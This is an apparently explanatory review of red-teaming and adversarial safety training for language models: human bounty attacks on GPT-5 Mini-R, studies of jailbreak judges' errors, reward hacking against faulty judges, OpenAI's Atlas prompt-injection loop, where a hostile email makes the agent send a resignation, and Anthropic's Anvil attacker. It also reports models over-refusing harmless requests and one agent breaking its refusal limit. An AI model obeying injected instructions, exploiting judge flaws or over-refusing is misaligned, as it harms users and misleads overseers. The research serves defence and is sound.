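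They also trained a version with random rewards as a control, because some earlier work had found that even random rewards improve Qwen models. On conflicts between system and user instructions, this version scored 41.1%, compared with 46.5% for the untrained model and 63.5% for the one with real rewards. The improvement therefore depended on the script's verdicts, not just on extra training.

Part of such gains can still come from over-refusal. When Zheng and colleagues turned off the model's written reasoning during training, the attack success rate fell further, to 27.6%, but the model complied with only 77.6% of the harmless requests. Tasks like OpenAI's, which reward a model for answering requests that only look forbidden, might have reduced this over-refusal, but the dataset didn't include any.

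The same tasks can also help models that read images. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind on them, then tested it on harmful requests split between an image and a text message. With the same safety instructions in the prompt, these attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on the text tasks, and 5.4% after training on a mixture in which half of the user requests appeared as images. Both teams tested their models with attacks from existing benchmarks, and these attacks did not adapt to the trained models.

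### The test with human attackers

OpenAI's researchers tested adaptive attacks with 127 human red-teamers, who could revise their attacks after each failure. The red-teamers were remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. They attacked three systems: the original GPT-5 Mini, the trained GPT-5 Mini-R, and GPT-5 Mini-R with an output monitor. Each worker was to attack ten combinations of a system and a task type, with a different one of IH-Challenge's 19 task types each time.

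The workers competed for bounties on top of their base pay. The bounty for each combination was $30 for each worker assigned to it, split equally among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. A single successful worker would collect all of it, while ten would get $51 each. This gave workers a reason to persist with hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves. At $510 each, the bounties for all 57 combinations would have totaled about $29,000.

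| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the attackers' success rate by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence is strong because the attackers could adapt, had money at stake, and often succeeded against the untrained model.

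The benefit of the monitor is less certain. The workers succeeded 31 times (11.7%) without the monitor and 19 times (7.1%) with it, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 10 percentage points. They also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored system, although a smaller share of those attempts succeeded.

The monitor was a second copy of GPT-5 Mini-R that checked each reply for broken rules. If it found one, the attack counted as a failure. Nobody reviewed the flagged replies, and a false alarm didn't count against the defence, because it only added another failed attack. In a real product, the same false alarm would block a good answer. On fixed tests, adding safeguards of this kind to GPT-5 Mini-R improved robustness only a little and reduced capability by more.

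The table covers 804 attacked tasks, but 127 workers attacking ten each would make 1,270. The three systems have nearly equal numbers of attacked tasks, so the missing tasks probably don't explain the differences in success. Attackers succeeded 31 times against GPT-5 Mini-R across 19 task types. If those successes were spread evenly, every type was broken at least once, so the results don't mean that most types had become unbreakable.

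In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5 Mini-R. The attacker was a version of GPT-5 that had no safety training, and it was rewarded whenever the script found that GPT-5 Mini-R had broken a rule. It rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed as training continued. The rate climbed much more slowly when the defender had the output monitor. GPT-5 Mini-R is therefore harder to attack, but an opponent with enough access and computing power can still make progress.

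Both tests used the kind of task the defender had trained on. Getting the model to reveal the PIN counts as a jailbreak, but nobody in these tests tried to obtain dangerous information. The evidence about unsafe requests comes only from fixed conversations, so it is unknown how well that transfer would withstand a determined person.

### How much the manual review contributed

OpenAI's published ablations vary the training tasks and the safeguards around the model. None of them removes the manual review of the graders or replaces the scripts' grades with human ones, so the drop from 36.2% to 11.7% measures the effect of the whole training procedure. People checked the graders and attacked the finished model, but they did not review flagged outputs during training.

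Research on graders in other fields indirectly suggests that the review was worthwhile. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders, mostly for mathematics and programming. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that a model could learn to trigger were much more damaging. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" ended up solving 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When the same kind of mistake occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

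A reviewer of graders should therefore look for loopholes that a model could find, since an overall error rate may hide them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes several software tools that can do some of this work, including one by Ray (2026) that tries many test inputs on a grader before training to find wrong answers it accepts.

OpenAI's researchers suggest training the attacker and defender together as a next step. They suspect that rewards assigned by a program may be essential for this at a large scale, because the two models could drift from the real goal if a fallible judge scored them. The five co-training experiments all relied on judge models or classifiers, so none tests this idea.

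Someone also has to decide which conflicts to include, because even a perfect grader cannot make up for a missing type of task. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that IH-Challenge had no examples in which two sources set entirely different tasks, such as one asking for a text in capitals and another for the same text backwards. They used scripts to write both a right and a wrong answer to each of 9,544 such conflicts. Adding these to part of another training set, NVIDIA's HieraSuite, raised the average score for resisting conflicts by 18.0 percentage points in one model and 10.5 in another. They did not add them to IH-Challenge or test adaptive attacks.

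Models also follow the hierarchy less reliably when the conflicting instruction comes from a tool's output. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), 32 model configurations obeyed the more trusted instruction 69.6% of the time on average in that setting, compared with 84.6% when a user challenged the system message. Agents that take instructions from many sources may need more than four levels, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy fell in every model tested as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12.

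## Studies of the judges' errors

OpenAI's reviewers could read the short scripts that graded IH-Challenge and fix mistakes before training began. Nobody can check a judge model by reading it, so researchers measure how often it errs by having people label the same responses and comparing their labels with its verdicts. Human review helps only where the automatic judge is wrong and the reviewer is right, so its value depends on the error rates of both.

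### Automatic judges compared with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses from HarmBench. One was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small chat models that Gao asked for a yes or a no. People considered about 270 of the responses harmful, an attack success rate of 45%. Gao's figures imply these results for the judges:

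| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | under 1% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses could suggest that attacks succeed half the time or almost never. The chat models were also easy to mislead. When Gao added different versions of harmless text around harmful answers that the chat models had caught, at least one version changed their verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3% for the classifier. Gao did not tune the instructions to the chat models, and larger models would probably do better. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it.

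*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better judges. Mu tested six judges common in jailbreak research on two sets of human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of the 330 in the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless ones. By Mu's figures, it missed 8% to 10% of the successful jailbreaks. Another judge used the same underlying model but asked for a single overall verdict, and more than a third of the responses it flagged in the second set were harmless. The wording of the judge's task can therefore matter a great deal. JADES's developers built the larger set, but JADES also came first on the other one.

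MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, got worse results on more recent models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested several combinations of judge models on 859 human-labeled responses to ten kinds of attack. The best combination missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would report an attack success rate of at least 37.9% even if every response were harmless, and the benchmark reports 18.65%. The 859 responses were probably harder to judge than most.

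A human audit for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard, the classifier that supplied Self-RedTeam's reward, labeled many refusals as compliance but rarely labeled compliance as refusal.

### Responses that a judge has already flagged

A reviewer of flagged outputs does not see an ordinary mixture of responses. The closest study to this situation is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from attacks on four models. A version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged every one of these responses as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the scores agree.)

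Four other judges then labeled a balanced selection of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses, was right on just 45% of one group of answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is probably due mainly to how the responses were selected. Schwinn and colleagues' sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognize, and keeps the harmless responses that one judge had already labeled harmful. Their result is therefore a much better guide to judges' accuracy on a review queue than to their average accuracy.

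The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. For some requests, the judges gave near-unanimous verdicts that people disagreed with. A second automatic judge may therefore add little in such a queue, whereas human reviewers overturned almost four flags in five.

False alarms are more likely when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag about ten in 10,000, and the attack needs only one flag to count as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

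*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a human audit of 500 of the 4 million completions that the same kind of attack produced from a small Qwen model. Only 14% of the completions flagged by one judge, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. But of the harmful completions that at least one judge flagged, Granite flagged 85% and the classifier 30%.

People also found 3 harmful completions among 96 that both judges had passed. The two judges passed about 3.8 million completions, so if the 96 are typical, both missed roughly 120,000 harmful ones. The same audit suggests that they caught fewer than 30,000 between them. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the audit counted partial and degraded answers as harmful. Still, both judges may have missed most of the harmful completions.

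### How a defender learns to satisfy a faulty judge

As with program graders, a judge's random errors do less damage than systematic ones, because training makes every high-scoring answer more likely, whether or not the score is correct.

Suppose the cinema's judge gives −1 to an answer that reveals the ending, 0 to a bare refusal and 1 to a safe, helpful answer, as in TriPlay-RL. It recognizes the murderer's name but takes a revealing hint for a helpful answer. With β at 0.2, the formula that Lambert derives for the best attainable model gives these results:

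| Answer | Share before training | Judge's score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the murderer | 60% | −1 | under 0.1% |
| Gives the murderer away with a hint | 5% | 1 | 49% |
| Refuses | 30% | 0 | 2% |
| Helps without revealing anything | 5% | 1 | 49% |

The attack success rate measured by the judge falls from 60% to almost zero, but the true rate falls only from 65% to 49%, and the hint becomes about ten times as common. If the judge also gave refusals full marks, the hint's frequency would reach only 12.5%, but the assistant would refuse 75% of the time. A reward for helpfulness reduces over-refusal, but it can also increase harmful behavior that the judge wrongly scores as helpful.

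Learning to exploit a flaw in the reward is a form of reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective through its omissions or artefacts instead of achieving the intended outcome. On safety tasks, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts stock refusals, generic answers that ignore the question, and answers that look safe but don't help. Its researchers use a large judge model to detect these. That judge is never used in training, so the trained model has had no chance to adapt to its errors.

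Attacker models can exploit a judge too, so *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* gives no reward for an attack that changes the request's meaning.

Schwinn and colleagues provide some evidence that optimizing against a judge makes responses harder to judge. They measured how well another judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless answers by Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on an attack that does not use a judge and 0.48 on a version of that attack that tries to raise a judge's score. They did not test defenders trained against a judge, which Lee and colleagues did with Jev.

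### Repairing the reward model first

ARES, which Liang and colleagues developed at Amazon, repairs the reward model as well as the defender. To find cases where both fail, a language model writes each attack and two responses to it, one harmful and one safe. The reward model scores both responses, and a separate judge scores the defender's own answer from 0 (safe) to 5.

ARES first repairs the reward model, using the responses it scored wrongly together with ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. It then repairs the defender by training it with rewards from the repaired reward model. Liang and colleagues started from Qwen3-1.7B, which they had already trained for helpfulness, and compared ARES with the same two repairs using a large existing safety dataset.

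| Measure | Before repair | Existing safety dataset | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe responses on StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU score | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Repairing only the defender, with the original reward model and 3,000 attacks, gave 86% safe responses on HarmBench. The full method used 4,000 attacks but had already reached 91% with 2,000, so repairing the reward model probably accounts for part of the improvement. Leaving out the data on wrongly refused requests raised safe responses on StrongREJECT to 99%, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests to 19%.

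When the researchers ran the search again on the repaired system, the share of attacks that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second search used the same taxonomy of attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an outsider with different methods.

People did not take part in the repair, but three security researchers labeled 100 responses from the search for weaknesses. They agreed with all of the judge's safe verdicts and 96% of its unsafe ones, which is good evidence that the judge selected suitable training cases. A judge model also scored the final safety tests, so people have not yet checked the repaired defender's answers.

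### A panel of five judges

Researchers can also check a judge's verdicts by comparing them with those of several other judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming program, to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An automatic scorer steered the attacks and flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged response independently, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

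Of the 6,840 flagged responses, 3,217 (47%) survived. The share ranged from 15.5% for one attack on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for another on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different scorer for the attack with the highest share, which may account for some of this range.

One judge had a large influence on the result. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged responses, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Whenever Gemini voted no, the other four all had to vote yes. Franco also calculated the attack success rate under other voting rules for two attacks that all three models had faced:

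| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the safest model under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough and better if three or more are required. A panel can make a comparison between models more credible when the ranking is the same under every rule. It cannot establish the true rate, because the choice of rule changes the figure severalfold.

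Franco read a small sample of the panel's unanimous verdicts and found no systematic mistakes, but did not audit the panel at scale. The panel's judges are much more capable than those Schwinn and colleagues tested, so they may share fewer errors. Like human reviewers of flagged outputs, they could not catch harmful outputs that the scorer failed to flag.

### Harmless answers that pass as jailbreaks

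*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a defence that deliberately uses judges' false alarms. When a model refuses a request, ProAct replaces the refusal with a decoy, an answer meant to be harmless but to look like a successful jailbreak. An automated attacker then records a success and stops searching, whereas it could have used an ordinary refusal to improve its next attempt.

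ProAct revises each decoy until an independent judge accepts it as harmful or the attempts run out. When the decoys' style was unrestricted, an average of 91% passed. GPT-5, a stronger judge, scored the decoys only slightly lower than GPT-4.1-mini did. On a scale where 5 means full compliance with the harmful request, their averages over 100 decoys were 4.52 and 4.80. On HarmBench, ProAct cut the success rate of the PAIR attack against Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 3%, and that of the X-Teaming attack from 100% to 52%.

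Zhao and colleagues report no human check that the decoys were harmless, so the 91% is not a measured false-alarm rate. It is still strong evidence that software can produce harmless answers that a judge flags as harmful. If such answers appeared in training, the attacker model would earn rewards for failed attacks, and the defender would lose reward for harmless text. A person who read a decoy in full might well recognize it as useless, but nobody tested this.

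### How often people agree

People agree well on clear cases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that three experts labeled 100 prompt-response pairs with 95% agreement, and that the best automatic judge, GPT-4, reached 88%. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, nine reviewers judged the same 40 responses produced under attack with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

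Those nine reviewers agreed less on the reasons for their verdicts. Reliability was 0.54 on whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and 0.63 on whether it gives real help in carrying it out. A yes-or-no verdict hides these differences, which matter if a developer uses the verdicts to decide what to change. After this trial, a single reviewer labeled each of the other 819 responses, so the judge's measured error rates depend largely on the accuracy of individual reviewers.

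Agreement drops when cases lie near the boundary of a rule, as it did among Ziegler and colleagues' labelers. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each response in a set that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels 72.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% across all the material, which included prompts. A language model had supplied those labels, so some mismatches may be its errors. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for 225 prompts from a dataset built around cases that a strong guard model had misclassified. A review queue is likely to contain many such cases.

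### Why reviewers disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish between disagreements that arise because reviewers misunderstand the task, because the policy is unclear, and because people's values differ. They studied 350 conversations in which 123 people had each rated whether the model's response was safe. For each rater, they fitted a set of simple rules that predicted the ratings, then compared those rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

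Some raters misunderstood what they were supposed to rate and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the model had responded safely. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Ratings also differed between groups. In one case, college-educated raters considered it unsafe to suggest tea for a cough, while those with less education did not.

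This comparison comes closest among these studies to measuring the effect of expertise. In the three examples that Oesterling and colleagues use to illustrate misunderstanding and unclear policy, the ordinary raters were stricter than the experts, so training on the ordinary raters' verdicts could have increased over-refusal. But the comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because the experts may have differed only in understanding the policy as its writers intended.

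A developer needs to know what caused a judge's error because different causes need different remedies. The cinema chain can retrain an employee who marks an answer as a spoiler because the customer mentioned the murderer. If employees disagree about whether "keep an eye on the butler" is a spoiler, the chain has to make its rule more precise. A majority vote would produce a label in both cases but not fix the cause.

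### Useless answers and misleading openings

A fluent answer to a dangerous request may contain instructions that would never work. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier research in which many apparent jailbreaks produced answers that were invented or practically useless. Reviewers may still count such answers as harmful, often because the labeling rules require it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelers judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Under the labeling guide for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an attempt also counts as harmful even if it helps very little.

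This is a reasonable standard for training a model to refuse, because a model that tries to help with an attack may succeed next time, but it is a poor measure of danger. As Ganguli and colleagues warned, it may take expert knowledge to tell whether an answer would work. None of these studies used subject experts or safe tests to check its human labels, and asking more people who lack that knowledge would not solve the problem.

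Reviewers can mistake a harmful response for a harmless one because of how it opens. Gao had two people label 80 harmful answers with harmless text added. They disagreed on five, and in two of these, one person had mistaken the answer for a refusal because it began like one. Franco found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A reviewer who sees only a preview would get many of these wrong. Length also caused errors when three researchers labeled 1,000 responses for *Code Red!* (2025). Many of their disagreements arose because someone had overlooked a short warning in a long answer.

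### Which errors a second human look corrects

Human review is most useful against false alarms, but it helps only if reviewers would make fewer errors than the queue already contains. A reviewer with the 73% accuracy reported in *BabelSafe* would get 27% of verdicts wrong. In Schwinn and colleagues' queue, where 78% of the flags were false alarms, such a reviewer would cut the errors by about two-thirds. In *Escaping Alignment*, only 12% of the completions that both judges flagged were harmless, so the same reviewer would more than double the errors, mostly by clearing harmful answers. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be wrong 18% of the time if their mistakes were independent, which is still worse than accepting every flag. Reviewers would probably do better on clear cases than on *BabelSafe*'s difficult ones, but a developer should measure this before letting human verdicts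 replace automatic ones.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends a judge with few false alarms for measuring attacks. A more sensitive judge may be better in a loop where people review the flagged outputs, because they can remove false alarms but do not see the harmful outputs the judge misses. Granite caught nearly three times as many of the known harmful completions as HarmBench's classifier, but people would have to read about seven flagged completions to find each harmful one.

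## Reports from systems in public use

A developer with a product can observe real attackers, who choose their own targets and may keep trying for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described using automated attackers to find and repair weaknesses in their products. Their reports include information that laboratory experiments cannot supply, such as how often real attempts succeed. However, a company usually gives all its customers a new protection at about the same time, which leaves no control group of unprotected customers.

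### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that protects this agent against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email causes the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

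OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would behave and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and test the draft several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker can learn more from each failure than an outside attacker could.

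Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack often succeeds only after a long series of actions. To make an agent transfer money, an attack has to keep working from when the agent opens the email until the bank accepts the payment. A reward for the final outcome can train the attacker even if nobody scores the steps in between. OpenAI writes that its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated red-teaming found simpler failures, such as a single unwanted action.

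When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that still work. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it inside the loop and respond in the same way. One round of this process led to a security update in December 2025 that gave every Atlas user a retrained agent.

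OpenAI reports few results. Its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. It gives no attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, and doesn't say whether the new agent over-refuses, for example by ignoring a colleague's email that the user has asked it to act on. Because OpenAI changed the model and the surrounding safeguards in the same update, a lower attack success rate for the whole product would not show how much the adversarial training contributed.

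OpenAI also does not say who confirms that an attack has worked, or whether a person looks at it before training begins. In its later GPT-Red experiment, staff assess the automatic checks on attacks. Of the human decisions in Atlas, OpenAI describes the user's most clearly. The agent asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to check these requests carefully. A user who declines to send the resignation letter prevents harm in that case, but OpenAI doesn't mention using such decisions in training.

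OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved. CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning and advises organizations to reduce the risk and limit the damage. If they are right, a good measure of a loop is how much harder it makes an attack. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its own safeguards.

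### Bug bounties and Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic protects its Claude models partly with safety classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a template that works for many forbidden requests with little change. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%, but the evidence that it was similarly robust came from synthetic tests, not another round of human attacks.

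Until recently, Anthropic tested these classifiers mainly through contractors and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. As the classifiers improved, testers found it harder to break them in the time available. In one bounty on the biological-weapons classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly serious jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

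The bounty result could mean that the classifiers were strong or that the testers were too slow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but met the goal on October 6, 2026.

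In November, Anthropic published details of the system, called Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes it as an agent built on Claude. Many copies of Claude attack the same target in parallel and revise their requests after each reply. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing reasoning and agent skills, whereas OpenAI trained its Atlas attacker for the job with reinforcement learning.

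Anthropic compared Anvil with the human submissions to its biological-weapons bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairings of question and classifier. Anvil was also used in tests on cyberattacks and on extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, which the model produces before it answers and Anthropic does not show to users.

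| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 24 pairings of question and classifier | Equal to Anvil in 1, worse in 23; weeks to months | Better in 23, equal in 1; 24 to 48 hours |
| Cyberattacks, 24 pairings of task and model | Tried 22, reported success in 11 | Succeeded in all 24; first success in 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning, requests sent before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

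The times in the table measure different things. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time with many copies working at once, while the bounty's 430 hours are human labor. The number of requests is a fairer measure of effort, and Anvil also did better on it. On the biological questions, its jailbreaks were more serious on average for the same number of requests. In the test on hidden reasoning, the first success might have been lucky, but by the time Anvil had sent as many requests as people needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The most serious leaks that people and Anvil found were about equally bad.

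Anvil may also have had better information, because it has tools for probing a classifier's scores that an earlier internal system lacked and an outsider might lack too. The human testers did not type every request by hand, since they sent about 2.04 million in the campaign on hidden reasoning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the biological-weapons comparison covers only one set of questions and safeguards, so it doesn't show that AI is better than safety experts in general.

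People still found more kinds of attack than Anvil did. Anthropic sampled the human and automated attempts on the biological questions and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of these, only people used another 18, and only Anvil used the remaining 6. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and its own 6 had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. If Anthropic had dropped the bounty, it would have gained more serious jailbreaks but missed a third of the known strategies. Some of the 18 may be too weak to matter, though a strategy that works badly against today's classifier could work better against the next one. The counts are approximate because they depend on the samples and on how Claude grouped the attempts.

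### Checking the successes in the cyberattack test

In the cyberattack test, Anthropic's review of the reported successes lowered the success rate from 50% to 9%. The outside experts reported success in 11 of the 22 pairings they tried. Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of the 11, another model with weaker safeguards or none had written or run part of the attack. Anthropic's rule required the protected model to carry out every step, so only two successes counted.

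Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring the protected model's safeguards, because they cannot stop work that another model does. It is less suitable for measuring danger, since a real attacker can use several models. If Anthropic had retrained its classifiers on the 11 reported successes, nine of them could have led the classifiers to block steps that were harmless on their own.

智东西 also reports a test in which Anvil attempted the same kinds of task with Claude's safeguards on and off. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the cost of an attack rose by up to 28 times. Because the attacker and the kinds of task were the same, the safeguards very probably caused the increase. Even with the safeguards on, Anvil completed the great majority of the tasks with Claude Opus 5.

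The measured attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. With a similar budget, Anthropic's earlier automated system succeeded on 75 of 124 cyberattack tasks (60%) and Anvil on 118 (95%). Switching from the old system to Anvil between two tests would therefore have raised the measured rate even if the safeguards had stayed the same. Anvil also tends to succeed more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so a company that upgrades its attacker has to test the old defence again.

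Outsiders cannot easily copy Anvil with an ordinary Claude account. The attacking model's own safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions when Anthropic left them on, mostly at the first request. This protection depends on attackers lacking an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Figures from before and after the changes

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning. A competitor can train its own model on this reasoning, which is known as distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large covert distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. The figures below therefore concern attempts to copy Claude's abilities and do not measure how well Anthropic prevents Claude from helping with weapons.

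Anthropic measured the improvement by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt to each version of the classifiers, and counting successful extractions in real traffic.

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to cause a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
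| | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Successful attacks in the fixed test fell by a factor of almost 80, but the new classifiers made success only three to three and a half times as expensive for an attacker that could adapt. The two measures use different units, but the contrast fits what Nasr and colleagues found for other defences.

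The fixed and adaptive tests both compare an old version with a new one under similar attack, so they are good evidence that the new classifiers are harder to beat. The adaptive test may still overstate the improvement. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the versions in the same order. But if Anthropic also improved the classifiers using those strategies, the classifiers may do better on the library than on untried strategies.

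A small experiment inspired by Anvil shows how this can happen. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an AI agent 12 hours to restore the safety of a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had lost its refusals. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, but it was not allowed to raise refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. On 337 new questions, the share of answers judged to help with harm fell from 71% to 0.2%, below the 4% for Google's official version. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 7.2%, which broke the rule. Skye and Eam could see this because they had withheld the second set of questions until the agent chose its final version.

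The live figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic improved other protections during the same period and says it cannot credit Anvil with the whole fall. In October 2026, it announced early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) calls this a reduction in suspected extraction. That qualification is useful because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so a campaign that escaped notice would be missing from both the earlier and the later figures.

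The mix of attackers can also change. Suppose a network of fraudulent accounts makes 800 of the 1,000 attempts in a month and succeeds in 40% of them, while everyone else succeeds in 5%. The overall success rate is 33%. If the company closes the network's accounts, the rate drops to 5%, even though the classifier is no better. The rate could also rise with no change in the classifier if the less skilled attackers gave up.

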